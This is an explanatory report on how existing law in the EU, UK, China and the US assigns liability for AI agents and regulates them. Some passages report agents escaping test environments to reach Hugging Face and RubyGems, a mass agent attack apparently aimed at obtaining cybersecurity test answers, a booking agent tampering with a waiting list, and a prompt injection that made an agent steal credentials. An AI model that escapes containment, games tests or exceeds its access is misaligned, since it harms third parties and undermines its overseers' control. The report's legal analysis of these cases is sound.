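Product liability is strict, meaning that the victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness, so it helps some victims of accidents that were nobody's fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is separate from the AI Act, covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 7(2), which Blycha and colleagues cite, courts assessing whether a product is defective consider its ability to keep learning after release. This will make it harder for a developer to argue that an agent was sound when it was released.

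The directive protects individuals, mainly against injury, damage to private property and the loss of data they don't use for work. A company can't use it to recover money that an agent wastes on bad purchases. It is also hard to say when one bad decision makes an agent defective. An agent that chooses the wrong supplier once in a thousand purchases may make fewer mistakes than most human buyers, whereas a brake that failed that often would clearly be defective.

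Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, bringing a strict liability claim alongside negligence and consumer-law claims (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The suit is about a chatbot, but a ruling that a model can count as a defective product would matter for agents too.

### Personal data and consumers

Data protection law can apply before anyone suffers a loss, and regulators already use it against the largest developers. On 8 October 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that ten of them, including Amazon, Google and DeepSeek, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so. The changes followed two years of scrutiny, according to Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The changes include clearer information for the public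 and tougher checks on safeguards, and the ICO is monitoring whether the companies carry them out.

The ICO has also made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems, such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The enquiries show that the regulator already considers agents to be within its remit, though they are not findings that anyone broke the law.

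For most agents, the core duties are clear enough. UK law allows an organisation to use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. In the Singapore trial from the previous section, an agent added unnecessary personal details to applications for social assistance. In the UK, the organisation responsible could be breaking the law even if every application succeeded.

Data protection law places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data, but it can be unclear who that is when an agent acts. Suppose an AI purchasing agent reads employees' emails to find out who needs a new chair. The employer set the purpose, but a software firm designed the product and the decision to open the emails came from the model. The ICO has asked for evidence on who counts as controller in such cases and will use the answers in its planned statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK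 ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). It also accepts that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with the law at all, and has raised this with the government. Data protection duties don't apply if an agent does damage without processing personal data.

Consumer law comes closest to treating an agent like an employee. The CMA's position is that a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for its staff, which gives British consumers a protection that vicarious liability doesn't give to strangers. But this only covers dealings between businesses and consumers. It doesn't cover an office buying chairs for its own use, because neither the office nor the supplier is a consumer.

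### Computer misuse

Hacking laws depend on permission, and it isn't obvious whose permission an agent needs. In an early American case, an online marketplace sued the developer of a browser agent that used customers' accounts on its site. It alleged that the agent entered password-protected areas and disguised its activity as human browsing. A district court ordered the developer to stop the agent's access while the case continued. At that stage, the court rejected the argument that an agent automatically has the same right to be on the site as its user. By mid-2026 the order was on hold pending an appeal, according to Baker McKenzie. If the court's reasoning is upheld, shopping agents will need consent from the websites they log in to as well as from their users.

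Criminal law has a further problem with intent. In Britain and Singapore, the basic hacking offence requires someone to know that the access is unauthorised. The gym-booking agent from the previous section tampered with the waiting list. If its user learned of this only afterwards, and its developer never expected it, neither had the necessary knowledge, and nobody can prosecute the agent. In June 2026 a US presidential order told the Department of Justice to prioritise cases against people who use agents to access data unlawfully. The order helps against deliberate hackers, but not where no human intended a break-in.

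### The parts of the gap

Blycha and colleagues call the shortfall in existing law the "legal attribution gap". Treating the parts of this gap separately is more useful, because some need a new rule while others need only a court ruling or better evidence.

| Part | Where the law stands | Kind of problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose act was it? | Civil courts look to the people and companies behind the agent. Crimes that require knowledge may have no offender | Largely settled in civil law, with a true gap in criminal law |
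| Did the agent have authority? | Software can make binding contracts. Courts have barely considered hidden spending limits or websites that refuse agents | Uncertainty about how rules apply |
| Was the harm foreseeable? | Courts ask about the kind of harm. In negligence, nobody pays for an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented | Uncertainty, plus a true gap for victims of blameless accidents |
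| Which firm was at fault? | Several firms may each owe duties, and contracts often shift the cost between them | Uncertainty about how rules apply |
| Can the victim prove it? | The usual rules of evidence apply, but the firms hold most of the records | Rules that are hard to enforce |

Whether the law has a true gap for blameless accidents is partly a matter of opinion. Negligence law has always left some victims of ordinary accidents without compensation, and legislators have mostly accepted this. The case for changing it is stronger if companies replace employees with agents. Someone injured by an employee's careless mistake could claim from the employer, but might have no claim if a well-supervised agent made the same mistake.

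Dividing fault between firms is difficult even when the AI is fairly simple. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes a retailer whose AI underestimates Christmas demand for a popular product, costing it millions in sales. The fault might lie with the retailer for relying on the forecast, the supplier of the application, or the developer of the underlying model. With an agent, tool suppliers and other companies' agents may also be involved. Victims may be able to sue other firms as well as the deployer. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed on the basis that a company selling AI tools to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of a representative.

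Proof may be the biggest practical obstacle. To show carelessness, a victim needs to know what the agent did, what access it had and who was supervising it. The deployer and its suppliers hold any records that exist, and even a complete log may not show why a model made a choice. The EU directive will help people with product claims, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect when proof would be excessively difficult. A small supplier that suffers a modest loss and has no product claim is more likely to give up.

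Governments can have the same trouble. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state sued in November 2026 over agents that had escaped the company's control. California alleged that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and was working constructively with the attorney general.

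### Do model developers escape?

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds gaps in liability for agents, "especially for AI model developers". Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also wants changes to make AI companies answer for their systems. But developers don't escape all responsibility, since the California statute applies to anyone who developed the AI and the ICO has obtained commitments from ten developers.

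California's lawsuit goes furthest. It centres on a July 2026 attack in which about 700 OpenAI agents targeted Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

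California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither was designed for AI. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The count could be much higher, but the state also seeks court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, and these probably matter more than the penalties.

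Even if California wins, the case will have little bearing on most businesses' agents, because OpenAI was running these agents itself and so was both developer and deployer. A developer is much better protected when a customer runs the agent. The UK taskforce thinks it may be difficult to show that a particular use of a general-purpose model was foreseeable, because such models have so many uses. If a criminal misuses the model, the developer is unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse.

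Contracts can further protect model developers. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the firms that build applications on models a "squeezed middle" because customers can hold them liable while the model developer may refuse to share the cost. Under English negligence law, these firms and deployers are more likely to pay than the model developer.

Model developers have no general immunity, but they have good defences against claims over what their customers' agents do. Those defences should be weaker when the harm comes from a known flaw in ordinary use. If a hidden instruction on a website makes a purchasing agent overspend, the developer would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because prompt injection is a well-known weakness. The developer could still argue that the deployer should have set a spending limit on the card. Courts have not yet settled how to divide the loss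 in such a case.

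## Does the EU AI Act already serve as a binding law on agents?

The EU AI Act is binding and covers AI agents, but its requirements depend mostly on an agent's purpose. From December 2027, an agent that screens job applicants will be subject to extensive requirements before it can be deployed, while one that buys office chairs will be subject to very few, even if it holds a payment card. Separate duties already apply to companies that train the most capable models, including models used in other firms' agents.

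The Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever that provider is established (Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Singapore firm that treats IMDA's framework as optional at home would have to obey the Act if it sold the same agent in Germany.

### How the Act classifies an agent

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The purchasing agent fits this definition because it uses an inventory and some web pages to work out what to order. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that agents in general are not a separate category but are covered by the existing definitions, though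 it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave a similar answer in April.

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the eight areas in Annex III. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A provider can still conclude that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, but must document its reasons.

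The intended-purpose test is hard to apply to an agent that can do almost any office task, because a provider might describe the agent as a general assistant while customers use it to sort job applications. Under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The law firm Paul, Weiss still described the guidelines as drafts in late July. If the Commission keeps this approach, a provider that advertises its agent for "any HR task" will probably have a high-risk system, even if its terms of service exclude high-risk uses.

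### A hiring agent and an office agent

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that reads job applications, questions candidates by chat and rejects the weaker ones. The Act lists employment as a high-risk area, so before selling the agent, the firm will have to manage its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, design the agent so that people can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. In most cases the firm assesses its own compliance, and no regulator has to approve the product.

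The employer, as deployer, will have lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the agent, keep logs, monitor how the agent works and tell candidates that it is in use. A rejected candidate may be entitled to an explanation of the agent's role in the decision.

The purchasing agent falls in none of the eight areas, so these duties don't apply to it. Its provider and deployer must still support AI literacy among their staff and obey the Act's bans, including the ban on harmful manipulation. If the agent emails a salesperson at a supplier, Article 50 probably also requires the agent's provider to ensure that the salesperson learns they are dealing with an AI. IMDA only recommends this disclosure.

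In July the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on Article 50. Its announcement named AI agents alongside chatbots, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

The difference between the two agents has little to do with the actions they can take. The hiring agent might only send messages, while the purchasing agent can spend money and perhaps alter company records. IMDA considers what an agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions, whereas the Act's test is mainly about purpose. Purpose is a sensible guide to some harms, such as unfairly losing the chance of a job, but not to how much damage an agent could do with its tools.

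An office agent can also become a hiring agent if the manager uses it to rank CVs. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving technical access. But the original provider owes no such help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

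Other cases are hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues ask whether an agent that trains staff on the job belongs to "education", and whether one that analyses leases becomes high-risk once the lease is in litigation. They cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% of which had no clear classification.

### The model underneath

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that firms build on them. Every provider of such a model must give those firms enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The most advanced models can also pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them against attack, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can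 determine whether it poses systemic risk. These duties apply to the model whatever customers do with it, so they also cover a model inside a purchasing agent.

A code of practice, published in July 2025 after nine months of drafting, fills in the detail for providers. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to join. Signatories must assess at least four risks:

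- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They have to test a model together with the tools and software that would make it an agent. They must also allow a safety margin for errors in their estimates and hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers another commitment, which requires each company to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and provides assurance on its risks.

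The code lists safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents, but signatories choose which are appropriate. It also doesn't grant the presumption of conformity that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, because under Recital 41 of the European Union's amending law such codes grant none. Providers can still use a code to demonstrate how they comply if the Commission has found it adequate, but signing it doesn't by itself establish compliance.

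The Act's requirements for models still in testing are less clear. This matters because several recent break-ins, including the July attack on Hugging Face, happened during tests. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports the Commission's view that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replies that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

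The Commission has the better argument on the duty to assess risk, since Article 55 expressly includes risks that come from a model's development. Gori's doubt is more convincing for some of the penalties, because an order to withdraw a model from the market achieves little if nobody is selling it.

### What applies now

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The other main parts of the Act already apply.

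| Rules | Apply from | Maximum fine for a large company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
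| High-risk systems in the eight listed areas | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

Giving a regulator misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The limit for each fine is the higher of the two amounts, except for smaller companies, which face the lower. The consultancy Sage IT gives the figure for the largest fine, and Articles 99 and 101 of the Act set the smaller fines.

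Even after the postponed duties begin, the European Union's amending law exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market until their providers significantly change the design. A firm that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. The exemption may not last long for agents, because their providers often replace the underlying model, but a provider could argue that a new model is not a significant change of design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

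The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, most systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems and deployers.

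If OpenAI sold a hiring agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while a national authority would supervise an employer that used the agent. If an independent software firm built the agent on OpenAI's model, the national authority would supervise that firm as well.

For systems under its supervision, the AI Office can inspect premises, order access and demand corrections. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. People harmed by an agent can't sue under the Act, but they may have claims under other EU laws. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several that apply to agent providers at the same time, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability.

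### How well the duties suit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues test the Act on an agent that is high-risk and runs on a model with systemic risk, so that all the main layers of rules apply. They find that even then, the duties fit poorly in five areas: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

Article 15 sets performance requirements for accuracy, consistency and robustness. Accuracy presupposes a right answer, but there may not be one when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Assessors usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness, so it has the same weakness. Robustness, meaning stable behaviour as conditions change, suits agents better, but the authors think the Act reduces it largely to backups and fail-safes. These would do little about failures that arise when systems interact, as when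 pricing algorithms at German petrol stations colluded to raise margins.

Their reading of robustness seems too narrow. Article 15 makes backups one option, but also requires resilience to faults that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, though only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or information. Technical standards may make these duties more concrete, but the authors don't expect them to set a minimum accuracy level.

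Misuse includes criminals running their own agents or hijacking someone else's. In one case, hidden instructions on a website caused Google's Antigravity agent to steal login details and code. Gardhouse and colleagues think the code's rules on staged release and restricted access are promising. But most safeguards screen for a single harmful request, while an agent can do damage through a long series of harmless-looking steps. They also criticise Article 15 because its list of attacks covers poisoned training data and deceptive inputs but not this kind of misuse.

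However, the list is not exhaustive, and a prompt injection can reasonably count as an input designed to make a model err. Providers must also consider foreseeable misuse, which under the Act includes interaction with other AI systems. The law therefore probably covers the hijacking of a high-risk agent. A longer list wouldn't solve the technical problem of reliably preventing it.

Agents pose a privacy problem because they carry information between settings. An agent that books a medical appointment may need to share the patient's history but shouldn't share their bank balance. The Act leaves most of this to data protection law, under which firms assess the effects of risky data processing in advance. But a deployer may not know in advance what data an agent will use. Data protection law already requires firms to review these assessments when risks change, so the AI Act need not repeat the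 duty. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge this but think the Act should have made the need for continual review explicit.

On equity, they find that the Act does little to spread the benefits of agents beyond voluntary measures and some help for small firms, but a product safety law is probably the wrong tool for that. Their criticism of how the Act deals with unfair decisions is stronger. Only some deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that assess credit or insurance risk. A private employer that uses an agent for hiring doesn't have to.

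The agent's provider must still check its data for bias. The European Union's 2026 amendments also let deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when strictly necessary, but don't require them to look for it.

The last area is human oversight. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand them, override them and bring them to a safe halt. An agent may work too fast for anyone to follow, and once it has sent an email or made a payment, there may be no safe state to return to. Making the agent wait for approval before it does anything irreversible, as IMDA recommends, would partly address this. Article 14 allows providers to build in such checkpoints.

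More worryingly, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must design and explain oversight measures, but that deployers have no clear duty to carry them out. This may overstate the gap, because deployers must follow the instructions for use. If the instructions require a recruiter to approve every rejection, an employer that switches off the approvals would seem to be in breach. A vague instruction to "ensure appropriate oversight" would be much harder to enforce, so enforcement depends heavily on how specific providers make their instructions.

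### A product that keeps changing

Gardhouse and colleagues also caution lawmakers outside the EU that rules tied to a fixed product will miss risks that come from an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings.

The Act has some flexibility. The draft guidelines take more than a provider's own label into account, Article 25 reassigns duties when a system's purpose changes, and signatories to the code must test models with tools attached. These measures help little when an agent's permissions grow but its purpose stays the same. If a company gives its purchasing agent write access to the customer database, the agent becomes much more dangerous but still isn't high-risk under the Act.

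### Many firms, each with part of the picture

Dividing responsibility among many firms can leave no single firm able to manage the whole risk. The model provider can't foresee every use, the deployer can't inspect the model, and the firm that supplies a payment tool may be neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act.

The best reply is Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers, including tool suppliers, on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The European Union's 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the duty doesn't apply to suppliers of free, open-source tools, or to agents that are not high-risk. A contract between a provider and its suppliers also can't cover every other company's agent that the provider's agent might encounter. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest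 that the AI Office or another central body pool the information regulators already collect, which would help with risks that no single firm can see.

### Watching agents after release

Their third lesson, on monitoring, is that regulators receive much of their information before a product goes on sale, while an agent's behaviour depends on what happens afterwards. Even accurate periodic reports from companies may soon be out of date.

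The Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release and report serious incidents, and it lets the AI Office investigate on its own initiative. The European Commission has also sought outside technical help with evaluating the safety and security of agents. These measures let regulators look more closely when they have a reason to, but fall well short of the continuous visibility that Gardhouse and colleagues want.

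Incident reporting also relies on companies to disclose their own incidents. Soares reports that the Commission has already acknowledged one failure to do so. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages, but OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. The Commission has since sent model providers its first formal requests for information, which cover security, outside testing and monitoring after release.

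The AI Office may not have enough people to do this work. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Gardhouse and colleagues report that the experts who led the drafting of the code had proposed 100 for the AI safety unit. Senior technical staff at the office earn the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and far more at the companies the office supervises.

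The European Union's amending law promises the office "adequate resources" but sets no figure. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs. But he thinks it doesn't have enough political backing, money or technical expertise to use them quickly.

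## What have China, the United States and other countries adopted or proposed for agents?

China and the United States have both produced documents specifically about AI agents, but neither has turned one into a statute. China's main document is a government policy that sets out plans for later rules. The main American one is a Senate bill that will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Existing binding rules are narrower, such as a Chinese permit requirement for phones with built-in agents.

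### What China's government wants

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. They were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation.

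The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". On a strict reading, a purchasing agent that kept no memory of earlier orders might not qualify as an agent. That would be a serious flaw in a statute, but it matters much less in a policy document like the Opinions.

Much of the text promotes agents, so the agencies that will restrict them are also responsible for spreading their use. The three bodies list 19 uses they want to encourage, including factory scheduling, medical imaging, credit checks and help with court paperwork. A CAC official told reporters that the document helps carry out the State Council's "AI+" policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027.

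The sixth of the document's 38 points deals with who decides. It calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions the agent may make once the user has authorised it
- decisions the agent may make by itself

Under the Chinese text, users must keep the right to know what an agent decides by itself and the final say over those decisions, and the agent must not exceed what they authorised. This resembles IMDA's levels of human involvement, but the Chinese text gives no examples, so it's unclear whether the agent buying office chairs may pay by itself or needs the manager's authorisation. As with the EU's rule on overriding an agent, the final say is of little use after an irreversible payment, so a company would have to ask the manager for approval first or provide a way to cancel.

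The eleventh point sorts agents by where people use them and how much effect they could have. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the relevant regulator will decide which uses to permit and apply measures such as filing (registering a product with the authorities), testing, and recalls to take faulty agents out of use. For lower-risk fields, such as entertainment and office work, the government plans to rely on companies' own compliance checks, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

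The Opinions don't list the sensitive sectors, but their support for mandatory technical standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security hints at which ones are meant. Geopolitechs expects the strictest treatment for agents used in financial risk control, medical diagnosis, government approvals and the courts. The purchasing agent would probably count as office work and get lighter treatment, even though it has a payment card. The EU AI Act has the same weakness, but the Chinese wording also mentions "potential impacts", which would let a regulator take the card into account.

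### Are the Opinions binding?

The Chinese text of the Opinions contains no penalties and no start date, so it doesn't support the claim in some reports that they are enforceable from 15 July 2026. In the opening, which the newsletter Sinocism prints in Chinese and English, the agencies say they are issuing the document to implement the State Council's "AI+" policy. They don't cite a statute that gives them power to bind companies.

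Official descriptions also suggest that the Opinions are guidance rather than binding law. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the Chinese government republished on its English website, calls them "implementation guidelines". When reporters asked what would happen next, the CAC official said the agencies would improve supporting policies, coordinate their work and monitor progress, but did not mention enforcement against companies. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development*, records the adoption of the Opinions on 8 May but no entry into force.

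The July date almost certainly comes from another document, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, five Chinese agencies, including the three behind the Opinions, published these measures on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures are binding. A Japanese law firm's translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that the agencies issued them as Order No. 21 and based them on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Chinese ministries use such numbered orders to make binding rules.

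The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide ongoing emotional interaction, so they apply to a companion app but not to a purchasing agent.

Product names may have added to the confusion. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would switch off custom "agents" in their popular AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, in July because of the measures, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested over lost chat histories. At least some of these "agents" were human-like characters for conversation, rather than software that carries out tasks. A binding rule can therefore change products quickly. One drawback is that Alibaba planned to end Qwen's broader agent functions too, although the measures exclude workplace assistants.

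The Opinions are therefore a government policy document that mostly sets out work for regulators. A hospital's agent will need to go through filing or testing once a regulator requires it under another law. Companies still have good reason to read the Opinions, which indicate what those requirements may look like.

### The rules that followed in China

Six months later, on 6 November, the industry ministry published a notice setting a binding requirement for phones, tablets and wearable devices with a preinstalled agent. Chinese manufacturers need a network-access permit for such devices, and the ministry has added agents to the permit checks. According to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), the manufacturer must have the agent's compatibility with the device verified during testing and have the device assessed for fraud risks. If the device later changes significantly, the manufacturer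 must report the change and submit it for testing as required. Agents on these devices should also carry a unique identity code based on national standards.

The notice also covers upgrades after a device is first sold. 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reports that a company must draw up a plan, obtain an expert assessment and consult on it before offering users an agent upgrade over the internet. The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps.

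东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026) describes the notice as the first to bring devices with built-in agents into this permit system. China didn't need a new statute because the ministry already controlled the permits. The notice applies only to agents that come installed on a device. If an office signs up for a purchasing agent on a website, no manufacturer has to test that agent for a permit.

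Most of China's other documents on agents are voluntary. On 1 July a national standards committee issued security guidelines for organisations that use agents (Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*). The same month, the China Internet Association released a pact on agents and personal data (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). In September the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which sets out general principles (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)).

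A broader industry pact followed on 4 November. Its 20 founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, made eight commitments on matters such as security, user protection and making agents work together. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) notes that a research institute under the industry ministry led the group. Although the pact is voluntary, companies that depend on the ministry for permits may find it hard to ignore.

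China may eventually pass a statute. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster progress on AI legislation. The plan concerns AI in general, and any resulting law may or may not treat agents separately.

### America's AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, is a bill and the closest thing the United States has to a statute on agents. Its official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows that Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it on 21 July 2026 as its only sponsor. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Warner had released a discussion draft for comment on 29 June.

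The bill's full name is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, and much of it concerns competition. Warner worries that large platforms will shut out independent agents or steer people towards their own (Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026)). The bill would therefore give users the right to appoint an agent to act for them on large platforms, on the same terms that apply to the users themselves. The June draft sets the threshold for a large platform at more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year.

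Platforms would have to provide an interface for these agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". A platform whose own shopping assistant has a fast connection to the catalogue, for example, would have to give rival agents an equivalent one. Under the June draft, a platform could charge reasonable fees for heavy use and set security standards. If it refused an agent for failing those standards, it would have to explain why, give the provider time to fix the problem, and report the refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The provider could then appeal to the FTC.

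The bill would change the legal position of shopping agents. The district court in the American case about a browser agent on an online marketplace was not persuaded that a customer's permission was enough. Under the bill, an agent on the largest platforms would generally need only the customer's permission and registration. But the right applies to agents that use the special interface. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that take over a user's browser and appear to the website as the user, as some agents do now.

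Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, places the idea in a long history of access rules. In 1968, American regulators required telephone monopolies to let customers attach their own devices to the network, which opened a market for new equipment. But more recently, the EU has struggled to enforce similar duties against Apple and Meta, and a 2019 Warner bill to open up social media platforms never passed.

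Even if the bill became law, it would cover few of the agents in this field. Biometric Update notes that the draft is not a general law on AI systems. It wouldn't apply to an employer's hiring agent or to the purchasing agent when it orders from a small supplier's website.

### Loyalty and care

The access right comes with duties for the agents that use it, which the bill calls "custodial user agents". Warner (2026), in *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, the June draft, sets out what such an agent must do:

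- protect the user's data, use it only for the task, and never use it for advertising or sell it
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing foreseeable harm, or acting against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission

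These duties resemble those a lawyer or a trustee owes a client. If an agent finds the same chair at two shops and picks the more expensive one because that shop pays the agent's provider a commission, it benefits the provider at the user's expense, which is the kind of conduct the loyalty duty is meant to prevent. The provider couldn't avoid the duty by putting the commission in its terms of service, because users can't waive the duties.

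Goodman doubts that anyone can yet verify such loyalty. An agent has to infer what its user wants, and a mistaken guess can look just like favouritism. Goodman also says the draft depends on reliable records of what an agent did and why, and that models can't yet reliably explain their reasons. This overstates the problem with the record-keeping duty, because the draft asks only for records of actions, which software can already log. But the log wouldn't show why the agent bought the more expensive chair, so the FTC might need other evidence, such as the commission contract, to prove disloyalty.

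Another difficulty is that the draft places these duties on the agent, which is software and can't pay a fine. Its provider must take "reasonable measures" to make the agent comply, and is responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. The provider of an agent that makes one very expensive mistake could argue that its measures were reasonable and one mistake is not a pattern. Warner could remove the doubt by placing the duties directly on the provider.

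### Registration and certification

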